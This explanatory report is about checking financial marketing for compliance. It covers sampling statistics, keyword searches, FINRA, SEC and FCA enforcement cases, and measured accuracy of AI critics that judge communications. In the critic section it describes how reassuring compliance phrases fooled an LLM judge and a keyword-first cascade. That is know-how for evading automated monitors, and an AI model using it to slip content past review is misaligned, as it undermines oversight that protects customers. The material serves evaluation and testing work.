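If a reviewer who misses nothing finds no violations in *n* random messages, the firm can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

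A sample of 300 messages with no violations puts the violation rate below about 1%. For a firm that sends 100,000 messages a month, that still allows up to about 1,000 violations a month.

If the reader catches only a fraction *r* of violations, the limit becomes 3/(*nr*). With a recall of 30%, the same clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 3.3%, or 3,300 messages a month. With a recall of zero, the sample sets no limit. A clean sample is therefore very weak evidence about a firm's messages unless the firm knows its reader's recall, for example from seeded violations.

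### Sampling more where the risk is higher

Most messages in a simple random sample are harmless. Suppose 20,000 of the firm's 100,000 monthly messages discuss performance or complex products, and 4% of these contain a violation, compared with 0.25% of the other 80,000. That makes 800 violations in the risky group and 200 in the rest, or 1% overall.

Stratified sampling means dividing the messages into groups like these and drawing a separate random sample from each, so the firm can read more messages from the riskier groups. The table compares four ways of choosing 300 messages. The last column gives the size of the simple random sample that would estimate the overall rate equally well, assuming the reader makes no mistakes.

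| Risky messages / others | Average number of violations in the sample | Chance that a reader with 30% recall finds one | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 / 240 (simple random) | 3 | 59% | 300 |
| 150 / 150 | 6.4 | 85% | About 470 |
| 200 / 100 | 8.3 | 92% | About 420 |
| 300 / 0 | 12 | 97% | None, because it leaves out most messages |

Stratifying helps a lot with detection and somewhat less with estimation. Reading only risky messages gives the best chance of finding a violation, while splitting the sample evenly between strata gives the best estimate of the overall rate.

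The firm has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose it reads 200 risky messages and 100 others without error and finds eight violations, all in the risky group. Dividing eight by 300 gives 2.7%, which is far too high. The violation rate in the risky sample is 4%, which implies 800 violations among the 20,000 risky messages. The estimate for the rest is zero, so the overall rate is about 0.8%.

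However, finding no violations in 100 messages is weak evidence. By the rule of three, it shows only that the violation rate in the larger group is below about 3%, so that group could still contain up to 2,400 violations, three times as many as the risky group. If the firm has misjudged which messages are risky, and violations are equally common in both groups, it gains nothing by reading more of the "risky" group.

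### Estimating a rate and finding offenders

To estimate its escape rate, a firm has to choose messages at random, within groups if it stratifies, and correct for the violations the reader missed. If a reader who catches 60% of violations finds six in 1,000 random messages, the escape rate is about 1%, not 0.6%.

Random selection is a bad way to catch one dishonest or careless broker. Suppose the 100,000 messages come from 200 brokers who send 500 each, and 40 of one broker's messages are misleading. A random sample of 300 from all the messages has an 11% chance of including any of those 40. A random sample of 20 from that broker's messages has just over an 80% chance, but the firm has to know which broker to check.

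FINRA suggests concentrating reviews on particular employees after customer complaints, internal audits, examination findings or questions from a regulator. It says a broker with a disciplinary history may warrant a larger sample. When a problem comes up at a branch, the firm can also have legal or compliance staff recheck emails that the branch's supervisors have already passed.

Targeted reading like this can't measure the firm's escape rate. The broker in the example breaks the rules in 8% of messages, and applying that rate to all 100,000 messages would produce an estimate of 8,000 violations. A firm needs both kinds of sample and should keep their results separate, even if the same people read them.

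### What keyword lists find and miss

Keyword searches are a common form of targeted selection. The software flags any message containing a word or phrase from a list, which the industry calls a lexicon. FINRA advises firms to fit the list to their business and customers, include industry jargon and any foreign languages they need, keep it confidential and revise it regularly. The search should skip the firm's standard disclaimers, because otherwise the software would flag every email with a footer containing "does not guarantee".

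Three invented emails about the Quillmere fund show where such a list works.

- "This fund is guaranteed to beat your savings account." The word "guaranteed" is on almost any list, so the software flags the email.
- "Most of my retired clients have moved out of CDs and into this fund." CDs are bank deposits for a fixed term, normally insured, and the broker is implying that the fund is about as safe. No word here is suspicious. Adding "CDs" to the list would catch it, along with every ordinary message about CDs.
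- "The fund has made money in nine of the past ten years." The problem is the 22% loss that the broker left out, and there is no word to search for.

Software can find omissions that a rule specifies in advance, such as the missing box in Quillmere's advertisement, but no rule specifies which missing fact will make a particular email misleading.

Brokers can also evade keyword searches. In 2007, FINRA warned that searches couldn't read encrypted files or text in images, and that a determined broker could avoid the trigger words. Software can now read text in images, but a broker can still easily write "you'll sleep well with this one" instead of "risk-free."

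Two enforcement cases from 2026 give partial counts of what automated searches missed. The first involved customer complaints at Merrill Lynch, not marketing claims. Merrill surveyed people who had phoned its call centers and searched their comments for complaints, using a keyword list taken from consumer banking. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints*, Merrill received over 220,000 written responses, reported 2,423 complaints and failed to report more than 1,600 others. The search had missed more than 85% of the unreported complaints. AltsWire's *Mismatched Compliance Lexicon Led to Thousands of Unreported Complaints at Merrill Lynch* links the 85% figure to 2023 and reports that nobody reviewed the unflagged responses for complaints.

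The 85% figure covers only the complaints that Merrill failed to report, so it isn't the share of all complaints that the list missed. The complaints the list caught are presumably among the 2,423 that Merrill did report. Combining the two counts wouldn't give a reliable recall figure either, because they may cover different periods.

The second case comes closer to measuring recall for misleading claims. FINRA (2026) found that supervisors at Great Point Capital had marked a broker's misleading emails "compliant." The firm's email review system had flagged 130 of over a thousand such emails, or at most 13%, according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*.

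FINRA brought both cases because the reviews had failed, so other firms' searches probably work better. Neither case reports a false alarm rate. Fairview says some of Wilson-Davis's search terms were too broad but doesn't report how many harmless emails they flagged.

### Messages outside the search

A sample or a search covers only the messages the firm has captured. FINRA (2026) described a firm that failed to keep and review hundreds of business messages its brokers had sent through unapproved channels. If a broker makes promises only by personal text message, even a flawless review of the firm's entire email archive could miss them.

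Technical failures leave gaps too. One firm lost about 22.6 million customer communications through coding errors and technical failures, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Deleting Electronic Communications Records*. Global Relay's *$65,000 FINRA fine for firm's multiple recordkeeping rules breaches* reports that J.K. Financial, a small California firm, neither kept nor reviewed any business emails for about seven months because of a fault at an outside provider. For years, the firm's procedures also did not name anyone responsible for reviewing email.

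FINRA suggests watching for a drop in a broker's activity on an approved channel, which may mean the broker has moved the conversation elsewhere. This is useful because it doesn't depend on reading the missing messages. In its December 2025 report, FINRA still listed inadequate samples, poorly targeted keyword searches and unreviewed messages in other languages among the faults it had found.

Firms would also like to keep fewer records, and SIFMA wants the SEC to stop requiring them to retain some internal messages, including automated and bot-generated ones. That would save money, but firms couldn't later sample the messages they had deleted. If one AI system sends another a false statement about a fund, and the second repeats it to customers, the deleted message may be the only record of where the mistake began.

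### Surveillance with language models

A language model can judge a message by its meaning instead of looking for listed words. Given the content standards, it might notice that the email about CDs implies safety. To notice the missing 22% loss, it would also need the fund's returns, as a person would.

FINRA's December 2025 report offers little evidence of how well such surveillance works, and it gives no accuracy figures for tools that review communications. It says that FINRA's member firms most often use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them. It suggests that firms test and monitor the technology, log prompts and outputs, and record which model version they used.

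Because the model can read every message, there is no sampling error, but it can still consistently miss some kinds of violations, and false alarms become a serious problem. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 28 million messages a day, it would produce about 280,000 false alarms daily, as many messages as the 1% sample that would take nearly 600 people to review.

A firm can estimate how many violations its tool misses by reviewing a random sample of the messages the tool did not flag. Suppose a model reads 100,000 messages and flags 2,000, and a person finds 300 real violations among those. The person then reads 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged messages and finds five more. At that rate, the unflagged group would contain about 490 violations, so the model would have flagged 300 of about 790, or 38%. Because the sample contained only five violations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from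 about 21% to 65%.

This calculation assumes the person catches every violation in the messages they read. If the person catches only half the violations in both groups, there are about 600 among the flagged messages and 980 among the rest. The model's recall is still 38%, because the person misses the same share in each group. But the firm acts only on the 300 violations the person recognized, out of about 1,580, so the model and the person together catch 19%. The same test works for a keyword list, and most firms that keep their unflagged messages could run it.

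## What enforcement cases show about violations that review missed

Enforcement cases are the most detailed public accounts of how marketing review fails, because regulators describe what the firm did as well as what its advertisements claimed. In some cases reviewers approved misleading material, while in others nobody read it or the person who wrote it also reviewed it.

### Material that nobody reviewed

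Several broker-dealers have paid social media influencers to bring in customers without having a principal check the posts. According to Troutman Pepper's *FINRA’s Crackdown on Firms’ Use of Social Media Influencers Continues* (2024), FINRA treats an influencer's post as the firm's own retail communication, subject to Rule 2210, if the firm paid for it, helped prepare it, or endorsed or approved it.

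In March 2024, FINRA fined M1 Finance $850,000 in its first formal disciplinary action over a firm's supervision of influencers. From January 2020 to April 2023, M1 paid about 1,700 influencers a flat fee for every customer who opened and funded an account through their links. It set no limit on what they could earn, so they had good reason to exaggerate. They brought in more than 39,400 accounts. M1 did not approve the influencers' posts before use or keep copies of them.

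One influencer promoted M1's margin loans, which let customers borrow against their investments, by saying there was "no set time period" for repayment. In fact, M1 could demand more collateral at any time and sell customers' investments without contacting them first. This is a product-terms error, like the tax claim in line 4 of the Quillmere advertisement. Even if M1 had sent the post to a principal, one who didn't know the loan terms might have approved it.

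Between July 2020 and October 2022, the trading platform TradeZero America paid several influencers to promote it, including one with millions of viewers. One influencer claimed to be up several thousand dollars without "even trying", and some posts called the platform free without mentioning that fees might apply. The influencers brought in only about 575 accounts. TradeZero agreed to pay $250,000 to settle charges over the influencers and over inaccurate privacy notices.

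TradeZero gave its influencers talking points that described its day-trading features but, according to FINRA, left out the risks. The influencers' posts had the same fault. A principal who corrected the talking points could have improved many posts at once, although influencers would still have improvised. The equivalent step with an AI author model is to correct its instructions before checking its answers.

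Webull Financial hired more than 400 influencers and did not approve their posts either, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FINRA Obtains $1.6M Settlement Over Influencer Posts*. One told followers that if they made a day trade that day, "you're on your way to being a millionaire." Almost any principal would have rejected that line. Some influencers also failed to make clear that their posts were paid advertising. In May 2025, Webull agreed to pay $1.6 million in a settlement that also covered late delivery of a required customer disclosure document.

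Robinhood Financial's $26 million fine in March 2025 was much larger, but influencers were only one part of the case. ThinkAdvisor (2026) lists failures to supervise paid influencers, respond to red flags and verify customers' identities. That list doesn't show that nobody at Robinhood read the influencers' posts, or how much of the fine was for those posts.

### Material that a reviewer passed

The Great Point Capital case is the clearest recent US example of supervisors reading misleading material and approving it. One broker's emails promoted private placements, which are securities sold without public registration. Many of the emails gave customers no factual basis for judging the claims and did not explain the risks. Dozens falsely described the broker as an investment banker, which supervisors could have checked against the broker's registration. FINRA found that the supervisors marked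 every email "compliant" and escalated none.

The emails went out from May 2019 to February 2022, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $250k fine on Great Point Capital for alleged rule violations*. Great Point took no action until a regulator's request prompted an internal investigation. It then let the broker resign. In April 2026, it agreed to a $250,000 fine, which also covered poor surveillance for manipulative trading.

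Great Point's procedures for trading surveillance were similarly weak. They did not tell staff what to look for in an alert or when to escalate it, and nobody checked staff's decisions to close alerts. If someone had reread a few of the emails that supervisors had cleared, the firm might have discovered the problem years earlier.

The emails may also have gone through the wrong kind of review. GRIP's *Former securities representative barred for allegedly refusing to provide information and documents* also describes an unnamed representative who, over exactly the same period, sent misleading private placement emails and LinkedIn messages without a principal's approval. If that representative was the Great Point broker, at least some of the messages needed approval before use but got only an ordinary email check.

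In other cases, it is unclear whether a principal approved the material:

- A firm paid $375,000 over several violations, including retail communications about private placements that exaggerated valuations and didn't say that the investments were speculative and hard to sell. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Private Placement Violations* describes the case.
- Another paid $85,000 because its webpages, emails and posts blurred the line between the firm and the affiliate that sold crypto assets, according to Raju-Salicki, in *FINRA Fines Firm for Crypto Communications Violations*.
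- A third firm settled similar charges over 33 communications, most of which did not prominently disclose that an affiliate was offering the crypto, as Raju-Salicki, in *FINRA Fines Firm for Disclosure Deficiencies in Crypto Communications*, reports.
- A fourth helped prepare emails about buying stock options from employees of companies that had not yet gone public. The emails linked to news about the companies, such as rising use of a telemedicine service, according to Souchet, in *Firm Fined for Private Placement Marketing Violations*.

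The published accounts of these four cases include no charge of failing to approve posts, which FINRA did bring against M1, TradeZero and Webull. So a principal may well have approved the material, but that is a guess, since settlements don't always include every possible charge.

These violations are subtler than the promise of becoming a millionaire. In the $85,000 case, a video promoted the firm as a place to "buy, sell, and trade" assets including several cryptocurrencies. This was nearly true, since customers did need an account with the firm to buy them, but it could still confuse customers about who was selling the crypto and which protections applied. Similarly, a news story about a telemedicine company can be accurate and still give readers a poor basis for buying its employees' options.

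The UK regulator, the FCA, has examined promotions that reviewers had already approved. Its May 2026 report, *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards*, covers ten firms that approve promotions for unauthorized businesses. Some had approved claims without evidence or let retail investors see promotions meant for professionals. In some cases, the approver had relied on another company's template instead of doing its own checks. One firm had to correct past failings, and some websites had to block retail customers. The FCA didn't say what share of the promotions it sampled were faulty.

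### Messages that principals reviewed themselves

MCAP, a New York broker-dealer, did not specify in its procedures who should review its principals' electronic messages, and it let some principals review their own. FINRA found that, as a result, the firm failed to reasonably review thousands of messages over about seven years. MCAP paid $125,000 in April 2026 to settle these and other supervisory charges.

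MCAP also had nobody supervising the head of a business that helped companies get their shares quoted outside the stock exchanges. That person, a former principal, sent the companies at least 27 misleading emails about the status of their applications. The recipients were not retail investors, but the case shows that principals can send misleading communications when nobody supervises them.

The former principal also used another principal's login and password, so more than 75 applications appeared to be the other principal's work. The name on a marketing approval could be false in the same way.

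### Problems that firms found and did not fix

FINRA warned one broker-dealer about problematic statements in October 2020, but the firm did not address them until November 2023, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Misleading Communications*. The firm paid $10,000 and agreed to revamp its website. FINRA, as the second reader, caught the violation, but investors could still see it for about three years.

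Firms can also fail to act on automated alerts. In April 2026, FINRA fined J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25 million, partly because it had not responded reasonably to thousands of alerts about one broker's customers. The alerts concerned the broker's investment strategy and trading, not marketing. J.P. Morgan has paid more than $55 million to customers who complained. Testing whether the software could detect problems would not have revealed this failure, because the software was raising alerts.

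### Firms without a working procedure

The SEC's best-known marketing cases against investment advisers involve hypothetical performance, meaning returns that no real client account earned. An adviser may advertise these returns only if it has adopted and follows procedures to make them relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. The SEC charged the following advisers with advertising hypothetical returns without those procedures.

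| SEC action | Advisers | What they paid |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Titan Global Capital Management | More than $1 million, including repaid gains and interest |
| September 2023 | Nine firms | $50,000 to $175,000 each |
| April 2024 | Five firms | Four paid $20,000 to $30,000 each; one paid $100,000 |
| August 2024 | One firm | $430,000 |

The SEC's first case under its new marketing rule was against Titan. WilmerHale's *Ongoing SEC Marketing Rule Enforcement Sweep Results in Charges Against Investment Advisers* explains that Titan advertised annualized returns of up to 2,700% for a crypto strategy. The figure came from a hypothetical account and assumed that the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a whole year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to roughly that number over a year, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic could have approved the claim. Titan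 disclosed some of its assumptions, but less clearly and prominently than the return. The payment that settled the case also covered several other charges.

The nine firms in the September 2023 sweep put hypothetical returns on public websites. Two also failed to keep copies of their advertisements. To prove the main violation, the SEC needed only the website and evidence that the firm lacked the required procedures. It did not have to show that any particular figure would mislead readers, so these cases are little evidence of whether the firms' reviewers could recognize a misleading return.

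One of the five firms in the 2024 sweep had more serious problems. According to The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Charges Five Advisers with Violations of the Marketing Rule*, the firm could not substantiate some performance claims. It also gave a fund misleading information about its own performance, which the fund then included in its prospectus. Anyone who checked the fund's advertising against that prospectus would have found that they matched.

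The other four firms paid less because they had corrected the problem before the SEC contacted them. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cracks Down on Marketing Rule Violations* reports that the firm fined $430,000 in August 2024 had posted returns from model portfolios on its public website. A new management team had arrived that March and cooperated with the SEC.

The SEC has since brought cases over other kinds of marketing claims. GRIP's *SEC’s Marketing Rule sweep hits nine IA firms with $1.2m in fines* covers a later sweep over untrue or unsubstantiated statements. In September 2025, the SEC charged Meridian Financial over violations that included a website claim about conflicts of interest, according to the law firm Willkie.

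SEC examiners also publish risk alerts, which describe faults they have seen at advisers. An April 2024 alert mentioned unsubstantiated claims, omitted facts and unfair choices of performance periods. The latest, from December 16, 2025, covers testimonials, endorsements and third-party ratings, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Exam Staff's Latest Risk Alert Regarding Compliance with the Advisers Act* (2025). It was the third on the marketing rule since June 2023.

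### The UK count of amended promotions

The FCA publishes a broader measure than enforcement cases, the number of promotions that authorized firms amended or withdrew after it intervened. That number was under 600 in 2021. It reached 10,008 in 2023 and 19,766 in 2024, according to the FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025). Better detection probably explains much of the increase, since marketing is unlikely to have become more than 30 times worse in three years and the FCA says new technology helped it identify noncompliant firms earlier and at scale.

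A single firm can also change the total a lot. Financial Institutions News' *FCA 2024 fin proms data shows increased action against misleading adverts* (2025) reports that one firm withdrew 6,792 promotions in the third quarter of 2024. Many were old promotions that it withdrew as a precaution, so they may not all have broken the rules. Without that firm, the total would have risen by about 30% instead of nearly doubling.

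Claims management companies, which help people seek compensation for a fee, accounted for 9,197 of the promotions, or 46%. These promotions came from only 46 companies and had nothing to do with investments.

The count also can't be turned into a failure rate. In the last quarter of 2024, the FCA reviewed 1,358 promotions, and firms amended or withdrew 3,697, according to the FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4*. The second number can be higher because one objection may lead a firm to change many similar promotions, and because the FCA counts promotions across platforms. The law firm Linklaters has noted that the FCA gets many promotions amended at once by dealing with a single large firm.

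The count also doesn't separate promotions that a reviewer had approved from those that nobody had checked. The FCA (2026) announced its annual report in July without updating the count for 2025, but it reported 2,329 warnings that year about unauthorized or potentially fraudulent firms.

### Why the cases do not give a miss rate

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 12 FINRA cases about misleading communications in 2025, out of 431 disciplinary actions. ThinkAdvisor reports that the 12 cases led to about $6.5 million in fines, excluding Robinhood's. By comparison, FINRA's analysts found faults in roughly 6,000 required filings a year from 2023 through 2025.

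That is about one case for every 500 faulty filings, but the ratio isn't the chance that a faulty filing leads to a fine, because the two numbers mostly describe different material. The influencer posts never reached a principal, and firms don't have to file ordinary emails. A single case can also cover more than a thousand messages, and a fault in a filing normally leads to a written request for changes rather than a fine.

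Regulators choose where to look. FINRA found M1's violations through a targeted examination of how firms win customers on social media. The SEC's sweeps focused on a type of claim it could find on public websites. Other cases start with complaints, which are unlikely to reveal omissions.

The number of enforcement cases also depends on regulators' priorities. FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, which doesn't show that firms behaved better. Willkie says the SEC has shifted its focus back toward fraud and manipulation. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Examinations Continues to Spotlight the Marketing Rule* suggests the SEC may now handle more technical marketing violations through examinations and save enforcement for more serious ones. Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, warns broker-dealers not to assume that the SEC's new agenda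 changes what regulators care about.

Regulators' choice of cases can make the more common failure look like the less common one. Suppose 1,000 violations reach investors, 100 because nobody reviewed the material and 900 because a principal reviewed it and missed the problem. Suppose also that regulators bring cases over 10% of the first group, because a missing approval is easy to prove, but only 1% of the second. They would bring ten cases about missing review and nine about poor review. More than half the cases would involve material that nobody reviewed, although such material accounted for only a tenth of the violations.

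The cases also rarely show how much the reviewers got right. FINRA's summary of the case against Great Point, which had about 200 registered representatives, omits how many misleading emails supervisors stopped, so the supervisors' recall is unknown.

The supervisors' misses, more than a thousand in all, were not necessarily independent. A supervisor who accepted the broker's first pitch would probably pass the next hundred like it. The case may therefore reflect a few bad judgments repeated many times, so it is weak evidence of how often a supervisor misjudges a new email.

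Most of these firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so nobody tested the evidence at a hearing. The findings are still useful because a regulator investigated the facts and the firm agreed to their publication. But the conduct can be years old by the time a case is published. Great Point's last misleading emails went out four years before its settlement, so the case is weak evidence of how well firms review messages today.

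Fines are a poor guide to how serious a marketing violation was. M1 was fined about $22 for each account its influencers brought in, while TradeZero was fined about $435 per account, partly for its privacy notices. FINRA also considers a firm's finances when it sets a fine. In an April 2026 case that didn't involve marketing, it gave Andes Capital Group a lower fine partly because of the firm's revenues and resources.

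The cases are more useful for deciding what to test. A firm that plants violations in its principals' queue learns whether they recognize a bad advertisement, but learns nothing about posts that never enter the queue, as at M1, or about warnings that nobody acts on. Suppose 90% of violations reach a reviewer, the reviewer recognizes 80% of those, and the firm corrects 75% of the ones recognized. The firm then stops only 54% of its violations, although a test of the reviewer would give 80%. To measure the whole process, the firm has to plant some violations where the material originates, such as in an influencer's draft, and track each one until someone corrects it or it is about to go out.

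## How accurately automated critics judge compliance

A firm can test an AI critic with seeded violations, just as it can test a principal. Researchers and one advertising regulator have published measurements of critics' accuracy, but no one appears to have done so for principals. Most of the models they tested are well behind the best available in December 2026, so the results are better evidence of which violations are hard for critics to catch than of how many the best current critics would miss.

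### How a critic reaches a verdict

Suppose an AI assistant tells a customer that the income from Quillmere's municipal bond fund is free from federal income tax. A well-equipped critic receives:

1. The answer, with the customer's question and any earlier messages that affect its meaning.
2. The written rule, such as the ban on misleading omissions.
3. Examples of answers that met or broke the rule, with reasons.
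4. Facts about the product, here the prospectus and the fund's current holdings.

The critic compares the answer with the rule and the facts, then returns a verdict. Some critics also return a score, the passage at fault, a reason or a suggested correction.

A critic without the product facts is in the same position as a principal who hasn't read the prospectus. Supplying those facts is hard because another program often has to pick out the relevant pages of a long document. If that program finds the page about the fund's purchases of municipal bonds but misses the one about its permission to buy taxable bonds, the critic will conclude that the prospectus supports the false claim.

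If the critic returns a score, the firm also has to choose a threshold. The table shows how this choice might affect the results for a batch of 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain a violation.

| Flag scores of at least | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 68% |
| 0.2 | 47 of 50 (94%) | 114 of 950 (12%) | 29% |

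The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an answer contains a violation, and suppose that releasing a violation costs *k* times as much as holding back a compliant answer. Releasing the answer then has an expected cost of *pk*, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should flag the answer when *pk* is larger than 1 − *p*, which is the same as:

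***p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)**

If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of containing a violation. This works only if the system's scores are accurate probabilities, so that about one in ten answers scored at 0.1 contains a violation.

*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that looks for hijacked advertising accounts. When a language model made the final decision, the system caught 92% of the hijacked accounts, but only 25% of its flags were correct. The team then used the model only to investigate accounts and based the final decision on a separate set of rules and statistics. Precision rose to about 45%, but recall fell to 66%. Which design is better can depend on how much harm a missed account does compared with a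 false flag.

At those rates, for every 100 hijacked accounts, the new arrangement misses 34 instead of 8 and wrongly flags about 82 innocent accounts instead of 276. It's an improvement only if missing a hijacked account is less than about seven and a half times as bad as a false alarm. A firm that tries to keep promises of safety from affecting its customers' view of risk would probably consider a missed violation worse than that.

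### Three designs and where they came from

A trained classifier is usually fast and needs little computing power, but its developers fix its categories when they train it. Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known example released in 2023, checks the messages going into and out of a chatbot against a list of safety categories.

Other critics are general-purpose language models that read the rule at run time, so the firm can change the standard by editing the rule. Language models became common as judges around 2023, after researchers found that their ratings of chatbot answers often agreed with people's. Some newer critics, such as DynaGuard (2026), combine the two designs in a model trained to apply whatever policy the user supplies.

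In a critique-and-revise loop, the critic explains what is wrong, the author model rewrites the answer, and the critic reads it again. In 2022, Anthropic used a similar loop in a training method called constitutional AI. A model criticized and revised its own answers according to written principles, and Anthropic then trained it on the revisions.

Such a loop can fix an answer that a simple filter would only block, but the critic could also approve a violation in any round. Suppose the critic misses a false tax claim 20% of the time, and the author model rewords the claim in each revision without removing it. If the critic's misses are independent, the chance that it approves one of the first three versions is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Testing the critic on single answers would still show 80% recall. None of the financial tests described below measures how often a critic's suggested revisions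 remove a violation.

### What advertising regulators have measured

FINRA hasn't published accuracy figures for the AI it is exploring for its own reviews. In Notice 26-14, it asked firms how they use AI to supervise, review or approve communications and what difficulties they have had. It also asked for data where possible, so the replies may eventually provide some evidence of accuracy.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK advertising industry's self-regulator, uses AI models to pick out ads that may break its rules. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects the ads from social media, search engines and websites. According to an ASA briefing note, the ASA's experts receive a weekly list of the ads picked out, with an explanation of each possible problem. The note lists financial advertising among the areas where the system is having an effect.

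The system scanned 28 million ads in 2024 and nearly 60 million in 2025, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* and the briefing note. (CAP, the Committees of Advertising Practice, writes the UK advertising codes.) The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that the system led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, or 23% of those ASA published.

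These totals show how much the system processes and what it helps to catch, but not what it misses. The same is true of ASA's follow-up on airlines' environmental claims, which found only five clearly noncompliant ads among about 140,000. But ASA estimated recall in one trial.

For that trial, described in its *Pulse Report* (2025), ASA collected nearly 6,000 online ads for alcohol and related products in early 2025. It gave a language model each ad's text and images, the alcohol rules from the advertising code, examples from past rulings and the principles its own experts use. The experts then reviewed every ad the model flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

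ASA estimated the model's precision at about 40% and its recall at about 65%. For every 100 ads with a possible problem, the model would flag 65, miss 35, and wrongly flag about 98 others. ASA considered this a good use of its experts' time, which is reasonable for a regulator that could never read all the ads itself. The same recall would be worrying if the critic were the only check before an answer reached a customer.

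The recall figure is approximate, and its margin of error is unknown because ASA doesn't say how many unflagged ads the experts checked. The experts also judged whether an ad *might* break the rules, so some of the 100 problem ads would probably prove compliant after a full investigation.

The model did very well on definite rules. For example, 48% of the ads for alcohol-free drinks had potential problems, nearly always because they didn't clearly state the alcohol content. It had more trouble with rules that called for judgment or depended on context, but it still caught some implied claims. It flagged "Gentle on the Waistline" as an unauthorized health claim, for instance, and ASA's experts agreed.

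A later project shows how a regulator can set a threshold to favor recall. In ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), a model estimated the ages of people in ads. To find people under 25, experts reviewed every ad in which the model estimated that someone might be under 30. The five-year margin meant more ads to check, but it allowed for the model overestimating ages.

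### A test on misleading crypto promotions

The published test that most resembles securities marketing review uses UK rules. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, had an AI model write 168 promotions for crypto assets, some compliant and some not. Several automated methods then judged them against either the rule that a promotion must be "fair, clear and not misleading" or the Consumer Duty's requirement to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

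The strongest method was a language model with 120 billion parameters, which received the standard and a set of examples. On ordinary promotions, it was right 96% of the time about whether they were fair, clear and not misleading, and 74% of the time about good outcomes. A keyword-counting program was right 52% and 54% of the time respectively, little better than chance. The test used only about 40 promotions per standard, so the model's true accuracy on good outcomes could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 87%.

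The judge distinguished compliant promotions from noncompliant ones better than the 74% implies. When Sarkar compared its scores across all possible pairs of one compliant and one noncompliant promotion, the compliant one scored higher in 98% of them. Many of the judge's mistakes on good outcomes therefore probably came from a poorly placed cutoff, and a better one might have prevented them.

The judge's scores were also poor as probabilities. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 22 to 27 percentage points. Sarkar corrected the scores with a standard method called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to a small set of labeled cases:

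**corrected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* × raw score + *b*))**

This correction reduced the average gap to between 4 and 10 points with only 20 labeled promotions. A firm that wants to set its threshold by cost, as described above, would need a similar correction.

The most worrying result came from misleading promotions that also contained reassuring compliance phrases. The judge's accuracy on good outcomes fell from 74% to 27% because it treated the phrases as evidence that the promotions were acceptable. Its accuracy on the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard stayed at 92%. The test included only 28 such promotions, so both figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

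A standard disclaimer might fool a critic in the same way. A firm can test for this by giving the critic the same misleading claim with and without the disclaimer. If the disclaimer doesn't correct the false impression, the verdict should stay the same.

Sarkar also tried to save money by using the language model only for cases where the keyword program had low confidence. This did nearly as well as the language model alone on ordinary promotions, with 94% and 67% accuracy. But when the promotions contained reassuring phrases, the combined system misjudged every one on the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard. The keyword program gave wrong answers with high confidence, so none of these promotions reached the language model, which judged 92% of them correctly when used alone.

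All these promotions were synthetic, and Sarkar was the only person who labeled them. The correct answer for each was the verdict Sarkar had told the model to write toward. Real misleading promotions may be subtler, since the people who write them usually want them to pass review.

### Whether critics apply the rule they are given

A critic can reach the right verdict without using the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Verdict Without the Rule*. They gave five open models up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas, including finance, data protection and the policies of online platforms. They then repeated each case with the rule deleted, replaced by one from another area or, where possible, reversed by changing "must" to "must not."

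Deleting the rule changed only about 5% of the verdicts, reversing it changed 7%, and replacing it with an unrelated rule changed 8%. The four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases when given the correct rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points.

This doesn't prove that the models ignore rules, because the facts alone probably made the answer clear in many cases, much as a reader can tell that a broker who steals from a customer has committed a violation without seeing the rule. Sadhu and colleagues looked at the cases where a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases out of nearly 4,000. When they swapped the rule in these cases, 73% to 100% of the verdicts changed. Some of that sensitivity comes from how they chose the cases, but the result does show that the models can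 use a rule when the answer depends on it.

The test may also make the models look less attentive to rules than they are. The standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the decisive part was sometimes missing. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding produced no significant improvement in any of them and made one slightly worse.

The fifth model, a version of Llama Guard, was right only 51% of the time. It answered "compliant" in over 98% of cases, so it must have missed nearly all the violations. The researchers had put financial and other rules into a slot meant for the model's own safety categories, and it had not been trained to use other rules there. The result is a reason not to use a general safety filter as a compliance critic, but it is weak evidence about classifiers trained for compliance.

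A critic that relies on what it learned in training is especially risky when the standard changes. It might keep rejecting all targeted returns after Rule 2210 changes in February 2027, even if the firm gives it the new text. The firm can test for this by having the critic review the same communications under both versions of the rule and checking that its verdicts change where the new text requires it and nowhere else.

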